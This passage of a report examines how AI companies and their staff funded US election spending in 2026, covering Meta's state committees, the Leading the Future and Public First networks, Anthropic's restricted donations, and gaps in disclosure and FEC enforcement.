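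AI may not have been Meta's main worry in Illinois. On 18 February, the week the spending began, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a fee on social media companies that he expected to raise about $200 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026). Legislators would also consider limits on the algorithms platforms use with minors and a two-year pause in data center incentives, according to *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*.

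The legislature passed a version of the fee on 1 June, along with a 10% tax on receipts from targeted advertising in the state. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026). This was a defeat for Meta, whose main business is targeted advertising. Kendrick had no vote on either measure because the winners of the 2026 elections had not yet taken office.

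### California

The largest sums went to California, where Democrats hold a supermajority and the legislature had more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the 2025–26 session, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026). Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent another $24 million for the same purpose.

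Wolffe's main example is Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. The state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and internal polling put her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a city council member in Cerritos. Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000, and two card rooms (gambling halls) spent $500,000 to help Briceño.

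In California, the top two finishers in a primary advance to the November election, regardless of party. Pulido advanced and then won the seat. Briceño says he advanced because of the money, and she is probably right, since she had led in the polls and the spending was enormous for a state legislative race. But she is not neutral, and campaigns tend to publicize polls that flatter them.

At least nine Democrats with business support won seats in November, as did almost all the candidates whom the new technology-funded committees favored. The winners included Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member who had help from a Meta-funded committee, according to Wolffe's *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026). Political analysts said in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) that the committees mostly won by backing Democrats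 in safe Democratic districts. The November wins, including Pulido's, are therefore weaker evidence of what the money could do than his primary is. Jackie Elward, a progressive with union support, won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco even though a super PAC funded by two billionaires had spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent.

Not all of this was AI money. A proposed wealth tax had alarmed rich Californians, and Larsen said it "woke up the sleeping giant". Another of his super PACs spent $3.3 million supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta and Larsen wanted the same moderate Democrats in Sacramento, but they evidently had different views on AI regulation.

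### How far the money goes

State legislative races are cheap enough that a company of Meta's size can easily outspend the candidates. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that spending on California's legislative races passed $128 million by 29 October 2026, up from $74.2 million in 2022. That averages about $1.3 million for each of the 100 seats on the ballot. Outside groups spent $9.2 million, about seven times that average, on one primary in District 67. An individual may give a California legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, so Pulido would have needed more than 1,500 donors giving the maximum to raise that much himself.

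Spending per resident gives a rough idea of how large the spending was relative to a district's population. The populations below are rounded averages. Far fewer people vote in a primary, so the spending per voter was much higher.

| Race | Outside spending for the favored candidate | Residents per seat | Spending per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas comptroller (Hancock) | $495,000 from Meta | 31 million | Less than 2 cents |
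| Texas Senate, average of three | $173,000 from Meta | 1 million | 17 cents |
| Texas House, average of eight | $27,000 from Meta | 200,000 | 13 cents |
| Illinois House, average of four | $188,000 from Meta | 110,000 | $1.70 |
| California Assembly District 67 | $9.2 million from several interests | 490,000 | $19 |

Meta's half a million dollars was spread very thinly across Texas, so Hancock's defeat is weak evidence of what the same sum could do in a smaller race. Tiffany Muller, who leads the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told Lee that spending on this scale can be very effective in legislative races, particularly in rural Texas, where media markets are small. The Illinois results are a reason for some caution, since Meta spent about ten times as much per resident there as in the Texas Senate races and mostly lost. Still, it is hard to believe that advertising at $19 a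 resident made no difference.

### Supporting friends or punishing opponents

All of Meta's reported spending in Texas and Illinois supported candidates rather than attacking sponsors of AI bills. In Texas it mostly backed likely winners. In Illinois it took more risks, and only one of its four candidates was an incumbent. The clearest attack was on Briceño, who was not a legislator and so had not sponsored an AI bill. The donors presumably opposed her because she was a union-backed progressive who might vote for many kinds of regulation. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was a much more open warning to legislators, though incumbents in Sacramento could also see the District 67 race as a warning.

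### What the records leave out

The Texas filings available in early April covered spending only through the end of February, days before the primary, so Forge the Future probably spent more in total than they show. California Leads received money from Meta, Google and other donors, and its total does not show how much came from Meta.

The largest gap is in the national budget. Meta's known gifts for the Texas and Illinois primaries total about $2.1 million, less than 5% of the $45 million apparently set aside for states outside California. Some of the rest may have gone to later races or other states, and some may still be unspent. Tracing it requires checking each state's records, and disclosure rules differ by state. White's public tracker of AI and crypto money is based on FEC filings, and Meta was not among the eight top contributors she listed in the spring, although Anthropic was,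 with $20 million. Meta publishes its gifts to its committees twice a year, but the list does not show which candidates benefited.

### Objections and Meta's reply

Muller, whose group is aligned with Democrats, argues that money on this scale lets companies effectively buy favorable treatment and discourages officeholders from opposing them. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, thinks the companies want to block any limits because a law is hard to reverse once it passes. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, which campaigns for open government, expects the companies to shape the rules to their advantage while AI regulation is still new.

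When reporters asked Meta about such objections, it repeated its complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws and referred them to Rice's statement. Meta also states on its website that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". In California, the industry says technology companies are speaking up for themselves like any other interest group.

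The last defense has some merit, since the sports betting companies spent more than three times as much as Meta on Illinois legislative races, for an equally self-interested reason. The promise to expect nothing in return is less reassuring. Meta says on the same page that it supports state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", so it doesn't need to ask anything of the people it helps elect, because they already agree with it.

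## Public First, Guardrails Alliance and the money behind AI safety candidates

Meta could fund its state committees directly, but Anthropic faced a legal obstacle in races for Congress. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and federal contractors may not contribute to candidates, parties or committees in federal elections, though their employees may give their own money. That November the *New York Times* reported that senior Anthropic employees were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and that its executives would probably give to a new network led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described the plan as a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit to fund them, with a goal of $50 million.

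### The Public First network

Carson founded the network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its parent organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends in Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which spends in Republican ones, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of White's tracker. A third super PAC, also called Public First, takes gifts from named donors and passes most of the money on. The structure closely resembles Leading the Future's, except that Public First's nonprofit gives to its super PACs, while Leading the Future's super PAC gives to its nonprofit.

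Carson said at the outset that Congress's failed attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 had mobilized donors. He aimed his later statements at politicians who might be afraid of Leading the Future. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," he said in June 2026. He has always conceded that his side has less money, and argues that it needs less because most voters already want AI safeguards.

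The tracker lists $23.3 million of spending in the network's first 14 races. Two-thirds of it supported Democrats, including $13.2 million for one candidate, Alex Bores. Excluding Bores, the network spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. In July, Public First Action also began a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted any AI bill to override state laws.

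### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. In its statement, Anthropic (2026) said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the opposing side. It mentioned no limit on how the nonprofit could use the money. The press assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. Bloomberg Government reported the gift that day in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

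The assumption was wrong. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by contractors. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected two months of news coverage. The mistake had probably helped the group by making politicians and other donors think a very rich company was funding its campaign spending. Transformer wondered whether Public First was too weak to be the competitive counterweight it appeared to be.

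Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million. This time Anthropic (2026) said publicly that neither gift could fund efforts to influence any "federal, state, or local" election. This restriction is broader than the contractor ban, which covers only federal elections. The company said it was giving more because AI models had become more dangerous, and cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

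Restricted money can still pay for some ads that voters might mistake for campaign ads. Public First Action ran an ad saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under tax rules. It is not public whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

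### Where the election money comes from

The nonprofit Public First Action had moved at least $15 million into election committees by the end of June. If Anthropic's gifts could not pay for elections, that money must have come from other donors. The tracker lists $5.5 million in transfers from the nonprofit to its super PACs between 17 and 24 February. In the second quarter the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy PAC, Axios reported, while the Public First super PAC sent Jobs and Democracy PAC another $3.3 million.

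Public First Action appears to have had enough from other donors to do so. On 30 June it said that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. That leaves about $60 million from others, roughly four times what the nonprofit is known to have sent to the super PACs. But the $80 million is the group's own figure and may include gifts made directly to the super PACs. In April its spokesperson would not tell Transformer whether an earlier claim of nearly $50 million referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, or how much of it could go to elections.

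Anthropic's gifts can still help the election effort indirectly. Suppose the nonprofit plans to spend $20 million on public education and has raised that amount from other donors. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education, the nonprofit can use that gift to pay for the planned work and send the other donors' money to its super PACs. The super PACs then have $20 million more, even though all of Anthropic's money goes to its permitted purpose.

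The February transfers began five days after Anthropic announced its first gift, as one would expect if the gift had freed other money. But the super PACs needed money then anyway, because Texas and North Carolina were voting in early March.

Tax law provides a second indirect benefit. Election work may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of total spending. If Public First Action spent $60 million from other donors, it could put just under $30 million of that into elections. Anthropic's $40 million would raise total spending to $100 million and the ceiling to just under $50 million, even though none of the extra election money would come from Anthropic. Transformer cautions that the real limit could be much lower. By June, the known transfers were well below either ceiling, so this benefit probably mattered less than the first.

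None of this suggests that Anthropic broke the law. Craig Holman, who works on campaign finance at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would violate the ban if it earmarked money for a super PAC and sent it through a nonprofit. Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not go to a super PAC. But outsiders cannot check how the nonprofit keeps the money separate, and Holman says the FEC seldom acts against indirect gifts of this kind.

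The group declines to name its other donors, but Carson said they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). He gave no names or amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $60 million came from these employees, how many people gave, or whether some gave because Anthropic had. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the secrecy, which seems inconsistent with the group's listing of "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

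### The named donors

People who gave directly to the super PACs appear in public filings. Anthropic could not pay for campaign advertising, but its chief executive and staff legally did so through these donations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million in May. The tracker lists five other Anthropic employees, who together gave about $2.15 million. They include the researchers Peter Lofgren, who gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and gave $400,000. Staff at Google and OpenAI also gave. Most of this money went to the Public First super PAC, which passed nearly all of its second-quarter receipts to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

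The largest individual donor in the first-quarter filings was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and has given to candidates of both parties, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had outsized influence on candidates' positions.

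Eliosoff is active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Several of the network's other named donors have links to the movement, so some of them might have given to politics anyway. Still, their accounts suggest that Leading the Future's early threats prompted some of the donations to its opponents. Public First Action said that its $20 million surge in late June was also a reaction to industry spending, which had targeted candidates who favored regulation. The group has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its account, since Bores lost his primary during the ten-day surge.

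### Guardrails Alliance

Two Democratic organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026. Unlike Public First, it is openly hostile to the Trump administration. In a *New York Times* interview at the launch, quoted by Blavity, Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the administration and the technology sector. She also said the group was not trying to match Leading the Future's spending and hoped to be a "political home" for people who feared the industry was buying elections, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026).

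Its money comes from technology workers, labor unions and parents. Its donors include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to *The AI Factions*, a post-election guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026).

The group said it had about $5 million at its launch and wanted to raise $15 million for the election cycle. Its super PAC reported receipts of only $741,777.63 through 30 June, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Some promised gifts may not have arrived by then, since the reporting period ended twelve days after the launch, and others may have gone to the group's nonprofit. By mid-October the super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million, which suggests that the $5 million claim was credible. That total does not show how much could go to campaign advertising.

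The gifts from OpenAI staff drew attention because Brockman was funding the other side. Seven employees gave more than $215,000, of which $200,000 came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. Three colleagues, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave at least $228,000 to other committees and candidates. He told *Wired* that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. The donations are good evidence of strong feeling among some of OpenAI's safety researchers, but seven donors are too few to show what most of the company's staff thought.

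Guardrails Alliance focuses on making the industry's support a liability for candidates. In October it announced $1.2 million in advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, two Republicans and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Action, apparently the group's nonprofit arm, warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Leading the Future had been making similar threats for a year.

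Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI. Gomez's race was a poor example of that danger because his opponent was a democratic socialist.

### Other safety-aligned committees

At least three more committees spent millions of dollars on candidates who favored stricter rules. The largest, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Its founders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026) reported that the committee spent $2.5 million in October on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. The other two committees, You Can Push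 Back and Dream NYC, supported Bores.

| Group | Known backers | Whom it helped | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | AI company staff, undisclosed donors to its nonprofit | Both parties | $23.3 million in its first 14 races |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Democrats | $6.5 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire | Bores | $3.3 million |
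| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Bores | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company staff, unions, parents | Mostly Democrats | $250,000 for Bores, $1.2 million announced in October |

Safety-aligned super PACs outspent Leading the Future on federal candidates. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts the safety side's spending at $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million for the industry side. The industry figure is slightly below the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin had counted for Leading the Future in mid-October, so the methods evidently differ a little. Neither total covers Meta's spending in the states or the nonprofits' spending on general advocacy. Even so, Transformer's worry in April about a paper tiger turned out to be wrong. The industry had raised more money but did not spend over $20 million of it.

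### What the two sides want

Anthropic listed four priorities that it shared with Public First Action when it made its first gift:

- Developers of frontier models should have to tell the public how they manage risks.
- Congress should pass a strong federal framework, and should not override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
- The government should limit exports of AI chips so that the United States stays ahead of authoritarian rivals.
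- Regulation should first target the most immediate serious dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Much of this is compatible with what Leading the Future says in public. Both networks want a federal law and want the United States to lead China in AI. CNBC found that both also support some guardrails and want to protect children online. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future's endorsement of the final RAISE Act proved the group does not oppose state laws. However, the group spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act.

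They differ most over what Congress must do before it overrides the states. Vlasto mainly wants consistency, asking for a "broad, national, consistent framework". Carson calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order", but accepts it only if the federal law is comprehensive. A weak national law would give Leading the Future the uniform rules it wants but leave Public First worse off than before, because the state laws would be gone. Both could in principle support the same strong law. Leading the Future argues that any such law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition. Public First's spokesperson accuses its opponents of using talk of a federal standard to hide their opposition to regulation.

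Anthropic's demands became stricter during the year. By July it thought transparency was not enough and wanted independent tests of dangerous models, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block a model's deployment. These demands go well beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Guardrails Alliance wants strict safety rules too, but it also supports workers' rights and opposes the political power of AI billionaires. Gage classes the group as populist because it worries more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

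### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business, according to White's tracker. White told NPR that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, gives a combined total of more than $180 million that includes gifts from Anthropic and from the opposing camp's donors Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It describes all of this money as the industry's attempt to shape its own regulation.

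The commercial motive is clear. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, so even a small advantage from regulation would be worth far more than $40 million. Anthropic already employs many safety researchers and presents itself as the careful company. Mandatory testing might cost it less than it would cost a rival that has to build a testing program from scratch. Anthropic also asks the government to curb distillation, the training of one developer's model on the outputs of another's, which would protect its products from cheaper imitations whether or not it helped national security.

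Anthropic answered the charge in its February statement, saying that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that they would not hold back small competitors. The California and New York laws partly support this argument, since their revenue thresholds spare start-ups the heaviest duties. The thresholds are less helpful to a company that outgrows them and then has to catch up with Anthropic's safety program.

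Some of what Anthropic asks for is hard to explain as a business strategy. It opposes overriding state AI laws unless a stronger federal law replaces them, although it would have to comply with the state laws itself. A government with the power to block dangerous models would probably use it first on the most capable ones, which include Anthropic's. The company may well believe what it says about the risks and also expect to do better than its rivals under strict rules.

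## How the money moves and what the public can see

Most of what the public knows about the AI networks comes from reports that super PACs must file with the FEC. With some patience, anyone can trace a gift to Leading the Future from the donor almost to the advertisement, but the public can't see who gives to a nonprofit such as Public First Action.

### From donor to advertisement

In the first quarter of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Leading the Future gave $5 million to American Mission, its super PAC for Republican races. According to an entry dated 20 March on Transformer's spending tracker, American Mission spent $341,943 to support Clay Fuller, a Republican running for the House in Georgia's 14th District. The money went to Summit Ridge Media Group. As of late April, that was the only company American Mission had paid for independent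 expenditures, according to a complaint to the FEC by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026). Summit Ridge, or somebody it hired, then made and placed the advertising. American Mission's reports do not name any subcontractors.

American Mission had reported only $250,000 from outside the network, so nearly all the money for Fuller must have come from Leading the Future's donors, although nobody can trace a particular dollar through a bank account.

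| Step | What becomes public | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives to the lead super PAC | Donor's name, date and amount, for anyone giving more than $200 a year | FEC, in the next regular report |
| Lead super PAC gives to a party-specific one | Date and amount, in both committees' reports | FEC, in the next regular report |
| Party-specific super PAC pays a vendor for an independent expenditure | Vendor's name, amount, purpose and the candidate | FEC, within 48 hours for $10,000 or more, or 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before a vote |
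| Vendor buys airtime | The order and its sponsor | The station's online public file |
| Advertisement runs | Name of the super PAC that paid | On the advertisement itself |

The last steps are easier to follow on television than online. Federal law does not require internet platforms to keep a public file, as stations must, though Google and Meta run their own ad libraries. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. In Utah, a Think Big ad praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another ad called Chris Gober, whom Leading the Future also supported, a "MAGA warrior". A viewer in either state would have needed to look up the sponsor's reports, and then Leading the Future's, to find out who was paying.

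### Through a nonprofit

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to Public First Action, and the nonprofit later sends $1 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The super PAC must report the nonprofit's contribution, but it lists the nonprofit as the donor, as the Washington Examiner explained when the network was forming. The original donor's name does not appear in any FEC report unless the donor earmarked the money for the super PAC. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return is not due until May 2027, with a possible six-month extension. The public version leaves out donors' names.

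Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First Action, told ABC News that the super PACs aligned with the group would disclose their contributors in their next FEC reports. They did, but one of the largest contributors they disclosed was Public First Action itself.

Leading the Future's nonprofit also keeps its donors secret, but the super PACs that pay for the network's campaign ads get nearly all their money from named people and firms. The public therefore knows more about who funds the industry side's election spending than about who funds Public First's.

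### Reporting dates

A super PAC may file its regular reports quarterly or monthly in an election year. A quarterly filer must also report 12 days before a primary in which it spends, but that report covers donations only up to the 20th day before the primary. A monthly filer must report each month's activity by the 20th of the next month. Under either schedule, voters cannot see who gave in the final weeks before a primary until it is over.

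Public First's early transfers fell into this gap. The nonprofit sent its super PACs $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February, and Texas and North Carolina voted on 3 March. A pre-primary report would have covered gifts only through 11 February. A monthly report covering February was due on 20 March, three days after Illinois voted. Voters missed little because of the delay, since the report would only have given them the nonprofit's name.

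Some groups use the gap on purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how Lead Left PAC, a group with no known tie to AI, spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries and legally timed its activity to keep its donors hidden until after the votes. Another new group, Kentucky 4th PAC, spent nearly $6.7 million against a Republican candidate and allegedly never filed the pre-primary report due on 7 May, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Pop-Up PAC Targeting Kentucky Primary Violated Federal Reporting Rules*.

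Leading the Future, by contrast, named its main donors about a month before the first primaries, in its year-end report due on 31 January.

### The Delaware vendors

The dispute over Leading the Future's reports is about whom it paid. In a complaint on 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding the companies that did their campaign work. Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge some $4.1 million, or about 94%.

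Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission Florida, which belongs to the same network. The super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of work, including television, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Think Big also paid Lantern for polling and direct mail. Some of the payments were for banking or payment-processing fees, which are an unusual purchase from an advertising firm.

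By late October, American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The combined $38.7 million exceeds the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin counted for the network's super PACs in mid-October. Part of the difference is probably polling, research and other overhead, which trackers of independent expenditures leave out.

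A committee does not normally have to list everyone its vendors hire. In a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said the campaign could report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's own suppliers. The commission relied on three facts: the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, the two had negotiated at arm's length, and the firm expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of the three is true of Summit Ridge and Lantern.

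It cites cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that paid people through an intermediary. Woody Jenkins, who ran for the Senate in Louisiana in 1996, paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. In another case, a campaign official had started the vendor.

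The evidence against Leading the Future is weaker so far than in those cases, where investigators could identify a person who arranged the payments or worked on both sides. The complaint names nobody who connects Summit Ridge or Lantern to the super PACs, and it concedes that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. The shared registration date and lack of outside clients do not prove that the companies did no work, but they are suspicious enough to justify an investigation, which is all the complaint needs to establish at this stage.

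A more recent case also favors the network. Campaign Legal Center accused Donald Trump's 2020 campaign of hiding more than $750 million in spending behind two firms (Campaign Legal Center, 2022). Three commissioners voted to dismiss the accusation, holding that a committee must name a sub-vendor only if the first recipient merely passes the money along. By that test, Summit Ridge could have a single client and still be a legitimate vendor if it planned or managed the advertising. Campaign Legal Center's lawsuit over the dismissal was still pending when the group filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

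Leading the Future told *Wired* that its tactics were legal. It did not respond to The Intercept.

The reasons for the arrangement may be mundane. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that the vendors may not want their names in FEC reports. Political firms usually work for one party and could lose clients by helping a network that supports both. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group hostile to the network, found that the lead super PAC also pays consultants through a company called Prusik Partners.

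Hidden vendors make the coordination rules harder to enforce. Reporters and rival campaigns usually look for consultants who work for both a super PAC and a candidate by comparing the two vendor lists, which doesn't work if one list contains only Lantern. The complaint does not allege any coordination.

### An FEC without a quorum

The FEC could not rule on the complaint during the campaign because it lost its quorum in April 2025. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation or penalize anyone. By late 2026 only two remained, both Democrats. The staff still published reports and flagged missing information, but more than 300 enforcement cases had piled up. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that nearly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

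Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved them on 1 December and that the full Senate expected to vote on 7 December, before Democrats take control of the chamber.

Confirming them would restore the quorum but might not help Campaign Legal Center much. Enforcement takes four votes, so a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans would have to be unanimous. The commissioners who took the narrow view of sub-vendor reporting in the Trump case were all Republicans.

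### The ban on contractors

The ban on political gifts by federal contractors, which limited Anthropic's options, extends to giving anyone money "for any political purpose or use", according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*. It also covers a contractor's own independent expenditures. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains that the ban does not cover state or local races.

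The AI companies' choices fit these rules fairly well. Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donations on elections. OpenAI, which also sells to the government, says it gave nothing to super PACs, though its president has donated to them. Palantir, which builds AI systems for defense and other agencies, is not listed as a donor to Leading the Future's super PACs, though its co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave through another firm. Meta put company money directly into state races, where the federal ban does not apply.

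The ban probably determined the form of Anthropic's gift, but it explains the others less fully. Meta had its own reasons to care about state legislatures, and a company worried about its reputation may prefer to leave donating to its executives even when it could legally give.

Fines for breaking the ban have been small. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC, apparently the first penalty of its kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. The Hamilton Company later paid a $56,000 fine for a $300,000 donation. Both fines were less than a fifth of the donation. Craig Holman of Public Citizen says that none of his many complaints about contractors giving indirectly has led to enforcement.

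### State rules

Leading the Future's Florida committee supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, and reports to the state's Division of Elections. Florida's online database lists contributors and payees, much as the FEC's does. In late April, it listed Leading the Future as the committee's only contributor and Summit Ridge as its only vendor other than a bank. A Florida voter therefore had to search the FEC's database to find Leading the Future's donors, and could not find the advertising firm in either database.

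California requires an outside committee to name its three largest donors of $50,000 or more in its advertising. A federal super PAC has to name only itself, so most viewers learn only that an ad came from "Think Big" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC."

### The 2026 ruling on party spending

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The limit had been $65,300 for most House nominees. The lawyers Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *NRSC v. FEC* that the ruling did not change the rules for super PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which still may not coordinate with campaigns.

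They expect parties to become more attractive to donors but doubt that super PACs will lose much money. An individual may give only $44,300 a year to a national party committee's general account, and a company may not give to it at all. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was about 280 times the individual limit. Parties also use coordinated spending to help their nominees in general elections, while the AI networks spent mostly on primaries.

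The Supreme Court said in its ruling that existing rules on earmarking and disclosure already stop donors from evading contribution limits, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The FEC, which enforces those rules, had by then been without a quorum for more than a year.

### Why published totals differ

Estimates of AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $70 million to more than $300 million. Most are defensible, but they measure different things.

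Some totals include pledges, which probably made up part of the $125 million that Leading the Future announced for 2025. When Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, Tech Oversight could not tell whether the money was new or part of an earlier pledge. Anyone who added it to the $125 million may have counted it twice.

Adding up every line of an FEC report can also count the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity, for a total of $125.1 million. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a page of White's tracker, puts the AI industry's gifts to Leading the Future at $75.1 million, $50 million less. The complaint almost certainly counted the firm's money twice, because committees report a partnership's gift under both the firm's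 name and the partners' names. The lower figure also fits the super PAC's reported receipts. The error is easy to miss because the higher total happens to match the $125 million the network had announced.

Transfers between committees in the same network cause a similar problem because the same money is counted twice. By the end of June, Leading the Future had sent about $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. The three committees' receipts add up to about $116 million, but only about $76 million of that came from outside the network.

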